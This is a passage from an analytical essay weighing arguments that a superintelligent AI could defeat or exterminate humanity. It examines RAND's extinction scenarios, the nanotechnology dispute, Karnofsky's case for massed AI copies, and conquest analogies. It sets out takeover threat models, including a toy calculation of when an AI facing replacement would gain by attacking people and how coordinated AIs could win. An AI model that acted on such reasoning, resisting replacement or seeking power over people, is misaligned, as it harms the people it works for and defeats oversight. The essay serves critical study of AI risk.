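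It may seem odd that such systems can settle famous problems in mathematics. Much of the explanation is probably that mathematics and code-breaking allow quick checks. An attack on a small version of HAWK either recovers the key within a few hours or it doesn't, and a computer can check a formal proof. An AI can therefore make a huge number of attempts and throw away the failures. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

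$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

Without a way to check its thousands of attempts, the AI would have little more than its original one in a thousand chance of picking a successful one. Even in cryptography, checking can take longer than discovery. Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

Politics allows very few attempts. Someone who tries to win over a government may wait years to see whether the plan worked, and a failure may alert opponents. Laboratory work allows more attempts because researchers can repeat an experiment, but the number is still limited because they can't make cells grow much faster.

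### How far the evidence carries over

AI systems well short of superintelligence have already found things in software, codes and mathematics that experts missed, and a superintelligence should find more. Years of expert review in these fields are therefore weak evidence that nothing is left to find.

The poor results in open-ended research are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a system that gave up early and misread its own experiments would not fit the definition. But they do show that AI can get much better at problems with quick checks without gaining good judgment. The successes are therefore not a representative sample of what AI can do, and we cannot use them to estimate how well a future system would persuade a government or run a secret laboratory. Checks in those areas would be slow and expensive for a superintelligence too. It could test some plans in simulations,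 but these would be only as accurate as its understanding of the people or cells being simulated.

None of the discoveries here is clearly of a type that nobody had described before. This offers little reassurance, because in nearly every case people chose the goal, which left the AI systems little freedom to come up with a new type. A researcher who asks for an attack on HAWK will get either an attack on HAWK or nothing, and both outcomes fit under headings that cryptographers already use. A better test would give an AI a broad goal in a safe setting and let it choose its own approach. The people watching would then have to recognize any new kind of plan.

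## What a list of attack routes can and cannot show

Writers who think people would lose to a superintelligence often describe one way it could win, and then add that the real AI would probably do something better. This is the *lower-bound argument*: if people can describe a plan that works, an agent that can choose from a larger set of plans can do at least as well. Let *H* be the set of plans people can describe, *A* the set open to the AI, and *V*(*x*) how well plan *x* would serve the AI's goals. If *A* includes everything in *H*, then

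$$\max_{x \in A} V(x) \ge \max_{x \in H} V(x).$$

Similarly, a chess player's best legal move is at least as good as their best pawn move.

The inequality is trivial, but applying it to an AI requires three assumptions. The AI has to be able to carry out the plans people describe, which may take factories, money or access that it lacks. It has to judge plans at least as well as people do, because extra options don't help someone who picks badly. And at least one of the plans has to work. Suppose experts can describe only one plan and think it has a 20 percent chance of being feasible. Even if the other two assumptions hold, the argument then supports only the conclusion that there is at least a 20 percent chance of defeat, not that people would lose.

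A single working route is enough to show that an AI could defeat people. If a critic shows that every route on a list fails, the list no longer shows that an AI could win, but this doesn't prove that it couldn't win some other way. Similarly, mathematicians failed for 87 years to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the question stayed open until one formula settled it.

Failed searches are still evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a chance *q* that a working route exists, and a chance *d* that people would have found one by now if it did. Once people have searched and found nothing, the chance that a working route exists is

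$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}.$$

If *q* is 50 percent and *d* is 90 percent, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If *d* is 10 percent, it falls only to about 47 percent. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that *d* is small when people search for routes that only a superintelligence might find.

A broad list makes *d* larger, provided it covers the areas most likely to contain a working route. As the earlier arithmetic showed, failures also count for more when the listed routes all fail for the same reason.

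### RAND's three scenarios

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity," because they thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try.

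This was a sensible design, because one good counterexample would refute the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is about what people can describe, so even if RAND had found no counterexample, people might still have been in danger from something it had not described.

It did not clearly survive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdicts, which are less reassuring than its reputation:

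| Scenario | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | People are too numerous and scattered for existing arsenals to kill them all | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI went after them | RAND could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out |
| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | The AI would have to work on an industrial scale without anyone noticing | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

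RAND calls the geoengineering scenario a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis, though the scenario doesn't fully support the lower-bound argument. It shows that the planet could become uninhabitable, but RAND couldn't say how an AI would help cause this, so it remains uncertain whether an AI could carry out the plan.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

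1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

RAND's requirement that the AI have extinction as its objective depends heavily on which scenarios RAND chose. All three are deliberate attacks, and an attacker would have to persist until the last survivors were dead. An indifferent AI that took the land and sunlight people live on could kill everyone without ever having that objective. Secrecy and persuasion matter only while people can interfere. Almost any route requires control over physical systems, but this requirement is so broad that an AI could meet it by paying people to do the work. Being able to run without human maintainers is the most useful of the four as a general test, since any AI with long-term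 goals would have to become self-sustaining before killing everyone.

How widely people are spread out also matters beyond the three scenarios. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. This spread is an obstacle to any attack route that has to reach people place by place. It doesn't protect against a change that leaves nowhere to live, which is why RAND's analysis found geoengineering much more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

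The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND never explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods, and adds that seizing power seldom requires killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01 percent. The bombing was not the only reason, since the German army had already overrun much of the country. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

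One reader replied that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND had asked only about extinction. That is a fair defense of RAND, but the Observatory has still identified a limit of dispersion. Dispersion protects people well from an attacker that has to finish quickly, but much less well from one that has already won and can take centuries. Whether a victorious AI would bother to kill the survivors then depends on how useful they are to it and what it would lose by leaving them alive.

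RAND mostly analyzed its scenarios one at a time, although it accepts that a capable attacker might combine methods. An attacker with ten methods can use them, alone or in combination, in 1,023 ways, and only ten of those use a single method. A finding that no method is enough alone therefore leaves most of the possible plans unexamined.

The list is more useful for deciding what to fix. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that could heat the planet and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make people safer from other people whether or not an AI ever attacked, but they would offer less protection against a superintelligence that could switch to another method of attack.

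### The dispute over nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains the best-known lower bound in the debate. It relies on molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines by placing individual atoms or molecules. Yudkowsky chose this example because he thought that detailed analysis had already shown what was physically attainable and that this was "sufficient to carry the point."

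In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tiny self-copying machines are possible because they already exist in nature. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day, and every cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following instructions.

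Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that an engineer could do much better than evolution. Evolution mostly proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself, so it often can't replace a bad design. In giraffes, for example, the nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck and back up, a distance of about 15 feet. Evolution also builds mainly with proteins, which fold into shape under forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out a design for an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this exact design would work, but argue that engineers need to find only one that does.

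Biology and Freitas's calculations support different lower bounds. Algae exist, so we know they are possible, but people have always lived alongside them and survived. The lower-bound argument depends on machines much better than algae being possible, and the evidence for that comes from Freitas's calculations about machines nobody has built.

Calculations like these can point in the right direction long before anyone can build the result. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books in the world would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, allowing 100 atoms for each bit. This was a cautious figure, since DNA uses about 50. A modern memory card holds about a 57th of the information in Feynman's cube, in a space roughly 100 times as large. Feynman was right that computers could shrink enormously, but more than 60 years of well-funded work has not reached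 the density he considered safe to predict.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into what happened when researchers tried to build such things. titotal, who did the chess experiments described earlier, is a computational physicist. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started a project to build a tiny factory that could make almost anything, including copies of itself. They planned to assemble it from diamond-like material by placing atoms mechanically. By their schedule, three of the project's four stages would be complete by 2023, and commercial factories would follow by 2030.

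Even placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface turned out to be difficult. The tool has to bond to the atoms to carry them, then let go once they have bonded to the surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing one's hand to each brick and then tearing it away. In one early simulation, the best tool pulled the atoms back off the surface four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

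Only one laboratory team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months, they had a few blurry images of a diamond surface. They couldn't see the atoms clearly enough to tell whether they had moved any, so they switched to silicon, where the work went much better. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

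This is weak evidence that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. One underfunded team working for ten months had little chance of succeeding even if success was possible. If that chance was 5 percent, then by the formula above, someone who gave the technology a 50 percent chance of being feasible should lower that to 49 percent. The main obstacle was also specific to diamond, as the better results with silicon show. titotal doesn't claim more than this, and says in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the post examined one method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

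The failure does more damage to the lower bound. Yudkowsky had treated the technology as something analysis had already established, but a decade of careful theory had not led to the first step. A better mind might have avoided some of the wasted effort. In 2004, before trying the experiments, Moriarty had predicted serious trouble based on long experience with similar equipment. But that experience came from laboratory work, and a superintelligence would need a source for such knowledge too.

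Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book does not depend on nanotechnology, and its main story of an AI takeover leaves it out. They still expect a superintelligence to develop "some technology at least as powerful." This is reasonable, but it is a prediction about attack routes that aren't on the list. It is no longer a lower-bound argument, because there is no described plan for the AI to improve on. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they give a different reason for confidence. They say that the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would eventually come close to the limits of physics. That may be right about the distant future, but we can't infer from it what an AI could build in its first year, when people might still be able to stop it.

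Some critics look for obstacles that whole families of designs would share. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a post on LessWrong, argues in turn against each feature that might make self-copying machines superior to living cells. For instance, a machine that worked by melting its materials would have trouble keeping one part much hotter than another at such a small scale, and one made largely of a rare material would have trouble finding enough to copy itself. Such an objection applies to every design with that feature, so it is more useful than finding a flaw in a single design, but it doesn't apply to designs that use some feature nobody has thought of.

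### Estimating how hard a technology is

Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. In July 2026 it proposed that researchers define a technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources that AI would need to develop the technology. The assumptions might cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can control.

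A simple model with invented numbers shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose a technology needs *W* years of a researcher's thinking and *m* rounds of experiments, each of which takes time *τ* and has to finish before the next can start. With *N* AIs that each think *s* times as fast as a person, and assuming that they can divide up the thinking, development takes about

$$t = \frac{W}{Ns} + m\tau.$$

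If *W* is a million years, a million AIs thinking at ten times human speed would finish the thinking in about five weeks. But 20 rounds of three-month experiments would take five years. Making the AIs another ten times faster would save only about a month.

A superintelligence could save much more time by learning more from each experiment, so that it needed fewer. How many fewer is one of the main disagreements behind the nanotechnology dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as mostly a matter of thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, asks whether an AI could destroy humanity without any trial and error. If every powerful new technology needed many slow experiments that people could observe, many unlisted routes would face the same obstacle.

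With Epoch AI's method, researchers can use the lower-bound argument without having to imagine a superintelligence. If a billion AIs that matched top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. A negative result would be less conclusive, because smarter AIs might still succeed. Researchers could repeat the estimate, assuming more capable AIs each time, to find out how capable the AIs would have to be for the answer to change.

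The method has worked before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get one there and gunpowder could not. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its examples because they were successes, so failures such as the diamond project should be counted too. That project's calculations were about putting atoms in place, but its experiments failed because nobody could see the atoms properly. An estimate is unreliable if it leaves out something that could go wrong, so the problem of incomplete lists applies here too.

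### A list made for policy

Governments have to set priorities before anyone has estimates like these. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

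The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe if organizations continued as they were, and if they took practical, affordable precautions:

| Risk | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

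Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with precautions, all 24 stayed at 5 percent or above.

These figures are very weak evidence about extinction, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* summarized the result as a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions," a much narrower claim than the experts made. In forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

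The figures also can't be added together. Eighteen risks at 10 percent each would come to 180 percent, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes probably overlap and that they didn't ask how likely at least one was to happen. They also acknowledge that the experts may worry more than most, since many volunteered and each rated only the risks in their own field. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess."

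The 24 risks come from an earlier review of 1,725 risks in 74 published lists, so this list is about as broad as any. It has no entry for "all other risks," and Saeri and colleagues note that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit its categories neatly. But some categories are very wide. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, persuasion, weapons development and AI systems that spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI's own goals or an accident. Most unlisted attack routes would probably fall under that heading, but a heading this wide gives a government less idea of what to prepare for.

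The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to which dangers deserve attention first. For example, experts thought precautions would reduce the danger from competition between developers by more than half, but would do less about the centralization of power. (The survey didn't ask which precautions would work.) A policy based on the survey would still need some protection that also works against dangers nobody named in advance, such as the ability to shut an AI system down quickly for any reason.

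### Is the appeal to unknown routes unfalsifiable?

When an attack route is shown to fail, someone who believes a superintelligence would win can reply that it would find another. Critics object that no evidence could count against such a belief. The Existential Risk Observatory partly agrees, saying that calculations can do little to prove or disprove a takeover scenario, which it calls an "inherently frustrating property" of the subject.

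Part of this complaint is too strict. No finite number of failures can refute the claim that some working route exists, but the same is true of the claim that some drug would cure a particular disease. Researchers can still become more or less confident that a cure exists as they learn about the disease. The formula at the start of this section works the same way, because each serious search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a working route exists.

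Unknown defenses and obstacles are a bigger problem for the argument. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an attack could succeed or fail, so if the possibility of an unknown route is a reason for fear, the possibility of an unknown obstacle is also a reason for hope. The argument still needs a reason to think the unknowns favor the attacker.

One reason is that a superintelligence would be better and faster than people at searching, and an unknown defense is useless until somebody finds it. This is a good argument about defenses, but it doesn't apply to obstacles, which can stop an attacker even if nobody knows they are there. Diamond surfaces were hard to image, and this held up Moriarty's team without anyone having to discover it first. The argument about defenses would also be much weaker if people had trustworthy AI systems nearly as capable as the attacker, and tests showed that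 those systems could usually hold off a stronger one.

Supporters also point out that an attacker needs only one route to work, while defenders have to block them all. But a route works only if every step succeeds. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan has only about an 11 percent chance. An attacker who could try ten such plans in turn would have a 68 percent chance that at least one worked, but if people noticed the first failure and shut the attacker down, its chance would stay at 11 percent. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on whether the AI can try again, or can plan so well that each step is nearly certain to work. Evidence that failed attempts usually give an AI away, and that people act on the warning, would weaken the supporters' argument.

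Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the history of technology. When physics permits some concrete feat and people don't mind how they achieve it, they say, someone often finds a way, and skeptics who called things impossible have tended to be wrong. This record probably leaves out many failures, because people remember airplanes better than inventions that never worked. It also shows that things are possible eventually, whereas an AI in conflict with people might need them soon. A fair test would take old proposals that physics seemed to allow, chosen without knowing how they turned out, and count how many succeeded and how long they took. If most had failed or taken many decades, the argument would be much weaker.

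The gap between current technology and the limits of physics is a weaker reason to favor the attacker. It leaves as much room for new vaccines, sensors and shelters as for new weapons, so it helps whichever side develops its technology first.

The test suggested in the previous section, which gives an AI a broad goal and lets it choose its own approach, would also help assess the appeal to unknown routes if researchers compared the AI's plans with lists that people had written beforehand. If more capable systems kept finding winning plans that weren't on the lists, *d* would be small and premise 4 would be stronger. If their winning plans were nearly always on the lists, people's failure to find a route would count for more, at least in settings like those tested. Supporters of the argument can reasonably say that no such result would prove people safe. But if none of these results would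 lower their estimate even slightly, the critics would be right to call the argument unfalsifiable.

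## Whether people could resist a superintelligence

According to premise 3, people could not stop a superintelligence. Writers who defend the premise may be making any of three claims:

1. People would probably lose a conflict with it.
2. People would certainly lose.
3. People could not prevent the conflict.

The difference between "probably" and "certainly" affects whether an AI would attack at all. Suppose an AI expects 100 units of whatever it wants if it leaves people alone and 110 if it removes them, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If its chance of winning is *w*, it gains by attacking only when

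$$110w > 100,$$

which means that *w* has to be above about 91 percent. An AI with a 90 percent chance would do better to leave people alone, although they would probably lose if it didn't. An AI that expects its developers to replace it has less to lose. If it could expect only 5 units by waiting, any chance above about 4.5 percent would be worth taking.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the second claim but reject the third, which is about what people can do before a superintelligence exists. They want governments to stop anyone from building one, because they think people can still prevent it but could not defeat one once it existed.

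### Better minds, or more of them

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose to a superintelligence because it would think better and build better weapons. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review, Kraus (2025) reports that they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The AI could draw on science that people don't yet understand. It might also think thousands of times faster than people, because the switches in a chip flip far faster than neurons fire. It could copy itself in minutes.

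The cavalry comparison assumes that the AI already has its weapons. A regiment from 1825 would have had little trouble with a modern engineer who knew how to make a machine gun but had no factory. The book addresses this gap with a three-chapter story in which an AI called Sable uses its knowledge to get weapons. Kraus objects that Sable succeeds partly because hardly anyone is paying attention. It can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. When a real AI system helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, leading developers were already testing their models for dangerous behavior, and the European Union had an AI law. These measures might not stop an AI like Sable, but a world as careless as the one in the story now looks less likely.

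Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made a case in 2022 that doesn't need superior minds at all. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Karnofsky's blog, starts with an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone trains such an AI, in around 2036.
2. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the same computers can then run several hundred million copies for a year.
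3. The copies earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there are billions.
4. If they coordinate against people, they can probably secure some hardware against shutdown and build up enough military strength to win.

The second step is a division. If training takes *C* operations and one copy uses *f* operations a second, the number of copies that the same computing power can run for a year is

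$$N = \frac{C}{f \times 3.15 \times 10^7},$$

since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With 10<sup>30</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>14</sup> a second for each copy, for instance, *N* is about 317 million. Karnofsky puts the total at more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

At first there would still be 10 to 20 working-age people for every copy of the AI. Hundreds of millions of copies of one system would also share its blind spots, which makes them less formidable than the same number of different experts. The argument therefore relies on the third step, when people would be selling the AI its chips and electricity.

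The date Karnofsky assumed no longer looks early, because AI agents have quickly improved at remote work, although they still fall short of professionals at much of it. Karnofsky also assumed that the technology would begin as a single system, but several companies now have models of similar ability.

The assumption that copies would be cheap to run has held up less well for the hardest work. Claude's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 over 60 hours, or nearly $1,700 an hour. At that rate, running 300 million such projects for a year would cost more than $4 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's annual output. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Karnofsky, because the HAWK project used more than one copy and worked at the limit of what AI could do. Prices may also fall a long way by 2036, but the first AI that can do a scientist's job may still be too expensive to run in the hundreds of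 millions.

Nothing so far supports the assumption that AIs all over the world would coordinate against people. Copies of Claude did cooperate on HAWK, but a person had given them the goal.

### From intelligence to power

Both cases depend on the assumption that ability brings power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputes this in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous gain in power, but Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have the kind of advantage over people that people have over mice. Davis raises the possibility that it would be more like an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over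 mice.

Davis also thinks speed matters less than Bostrom supposed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that this is true of a mathematics problem with no deadline, but that in a conflict, the side that needs ten times as long may be dead before it finishes. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI also denies that the AI would have to be all-powerful, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is a lot humans can't do.

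MIRI's next comparison is less persuasive. Someone who went back a thousand years with any modern knowledge and technology they wanted could perhaps become the most powerful person alive. But this traveler, like the modern army, arrives with the equipment already made, while a fast mind in a data center has only the knowledge. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, building the accelerator might take longer than the thinking. People would then find it easier to monitor the AI.

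Definitions can obscure the gap between intelligence and power. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six "cognitive superpowers," including strategy, hacking and technology research. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. An AI with all six would overcome human resistance almost by definition, so the question is whether any AI would acquire them.

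One member of the reading group pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had brains like ours but capabilities closer to those of chimpanzees than to those of a modern person with the internet. On this view, human power came mostly from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. Another member objected that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. If the first member is right, an AI would not have to start where Stone Age people did. It could read most of what people have written, and one copy could pass a new skill to every other copy. It would still lack engineers' factories and the knowledge they have never written down.

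Davis is right that intelligence doesn't produce power by itself, so people have some protection while they own nearly everything an AI would need. They would lose that protection if they handed those things over.

### The limits of prediction

Strategy requires some ability to predict events, and chaos limits what any mind can predict. Some critics infer that extra intelligence soon stops being useful. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes one of them, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence.

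Sotala accepts that the limits are real but doubts that people are close to them. The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The tournament measured errors with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave a probability *p* to what actually happened scores

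$$B = 2(1-p)^2.$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a coin toss scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, the same as someone who always gave the right answer a 65 percent chance. The other volunteers scored 0.37, equivalent to 57 percent. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, and they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

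So fairly small differences between people tripled how far ahead they could forecast with the same accuracy. Sotala adds that people can usually keep track of only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will develop. An AI could track many more, and could correct its model whenever a forecast turned out wrong.

These results don't extend very far into the future, however. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, who later ran the tournament, experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They argued that no one could have foreseen the 20th century, since it would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

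A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI answers that an AI wouldn't need perfect forecasts to wipe out humanity, only much better ones than people have. Whether that would be enough depends on how many chances the AI gets. Sotala mentions poker and war as activities where good judgment reliably improves the odds but luck still matters. A poker player with a 55 percent chance of winning each hand has a better than 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,001 hands, but only a 55 percent chance if everything depends on one hand. The limits of prediction therefore give people some protection against a single great gamble, but little against an AI that gains ground through thousands of small decisions, none of which risks much.

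### Problems that are hard for any mind

Pebblebed, an investment firm, argues in its essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025) that mathematics limits what even a superintelligence could do. For many problems, computer scientists know how to check an answer quickly but not how to find one quickly. One example is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits under a bag's weight limit. When the essay appeared, nearly all researchers expected that no method could solve every case of such problems quickly, though nobody had proved it. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not have such a method. Cryptographers already build barriers out of hard problems, and Pebblebed suggests that people do the same against AI.

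Such a barrier can be very strong. An attacker guessing keys for the cipher AES-128 with a billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one.

But cryptographers usually can't prove that a cipher is hard to break. They infer it from experts' failure to break it, which turned out to be poor evidence that HAWK was secure. AES has survived, so the results of 2026 are a reason to distrust newer schemes more than old ones. Hardness also applies to finding exact answers in the worst cases, and a good approximation is often enough, as with the route through nearly two million cities. An AI that wanted to win over a population or run a profitable company might never have to solve an intractable problem.

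An intractable problem can protect a particular secret or machine, possibly forever, but it doesn't protect people in general, because an AI that couldn't break a code could try something else.

### Waiting for experiments

Experiments take time no matter how fast the experimenter thinks, as the earlier model of technology development showed. Kraus doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could quickly invent anything like microscopic self-copying factories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such an AI would learn more from existing data, run simulations, design machines with wide safety margins to allow for what it didn't know, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

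These are all sensible ways to save time, and human engineers use all of them. Engineers still build prototypes, though, because simulations leave out whatever their designers didn't know about. A superintelligence would probably need to build some for the same reason.

In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that superintelligent systems would at first have trouble affecting the physical world. He thinks they would put their resources into robotics and could build a robot economy within months by converting car factories. In the meantime, they might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. If so, the systems would soon have enough robots to do physical work, but until then people would be supplying the factories and the labor.

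Slow experiments only delay an AI. The delay gives people time to notice what is happening and stop it, if they still have the means, but this helps very little if they welcome the new factories.

### Conquerors and animals

Since no one has fought a superintelligence, both sides look to history. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests in which a small force with a modest technical lead overcame a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and had defeated an empire of several million people two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

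Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need miraculous technology to take over the world. He thinks the Europeans won partly through better weapons and partly through diplomatic skill gained from earlier conquests. An AI would lack that experience, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it.

Cortés relied on local allies to conquer Mexico. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army. Much of the fighting was between peoples already living in Mexico. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings more allies for the next one. An AI might likewise win by advising one group of humans fighting another,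 so people might never face it as a single side. The Spanish later broke their treaties with Cortés's allies, which anyone tempted to join an AI could take as a warning.

Disease is the other common explanation for these conquests. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. After readers pointed this out, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without any plague.

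But Afonso took ports and didn't conquer the empires behind them. Jason Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies, and above all by deferring to powerful states outside Europe. A StrategyPage review of his book adds that Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease did more than military superiority. So in Kokotajlo's three cases, total conquest happened only where there were epidemics. That weakens the claim that a small lead is enough, but not the claim that a large one is, since Europeans did conquer most of Africa once they had industrial weapons.

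*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects many more examples, including the Norman conquest of England and the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. A list of successful conquests can't show how often conquest succeeds. Even this one includes Napoleon, whom a coalition finally defeated, and Julius Caesar, whom Roman senators killed. Kokotajlo knows of roughly six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved, and says that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same.

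None of these conquerors depended on the enemy as an AI would. Cortés could feed his army from the land and from his allies, so the Aztecs did not control his supplies the way people control an AI's chips and power. The analogies fit better once an AI has its own supplies or enough human allies to provide them, which is also when people are most vulnerable, according to the earlier section on labor.

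The comparison with animals has a similar weakness. Humans control the fate of gorillas and horses, but a reader of The Argument, an online magazine, points out that they have not got rid of the mosquito that carries malaria, even though they would benefit if it disappeared. Rats and pigeons have done well too. These cases show that a smarter species can't always remove another at will, but they aren't very comforting, because mosquitoes survive by being tiny and breeding fast. People are large, take many years to grow up and mostly depend on farms, so in this respect they are more like the big mammals that humans have wiped out.

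### Rival AIs and AI defenders

If many companies and governments had powerful AI, the systems might keep one another in check, so people might not have to face a superintelligence alone. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a possible future in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a good reply to many frightening stories about AI, but not to one in which AIs in general have goals unlike people's and are willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the strength of all the AIs compared with that of all the people.

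So the important question is whether the AIs would fail together. Suppose there are five leading systems, and each has a 30 percent chance of being willing to join a plot against people. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five would join is

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024,$$

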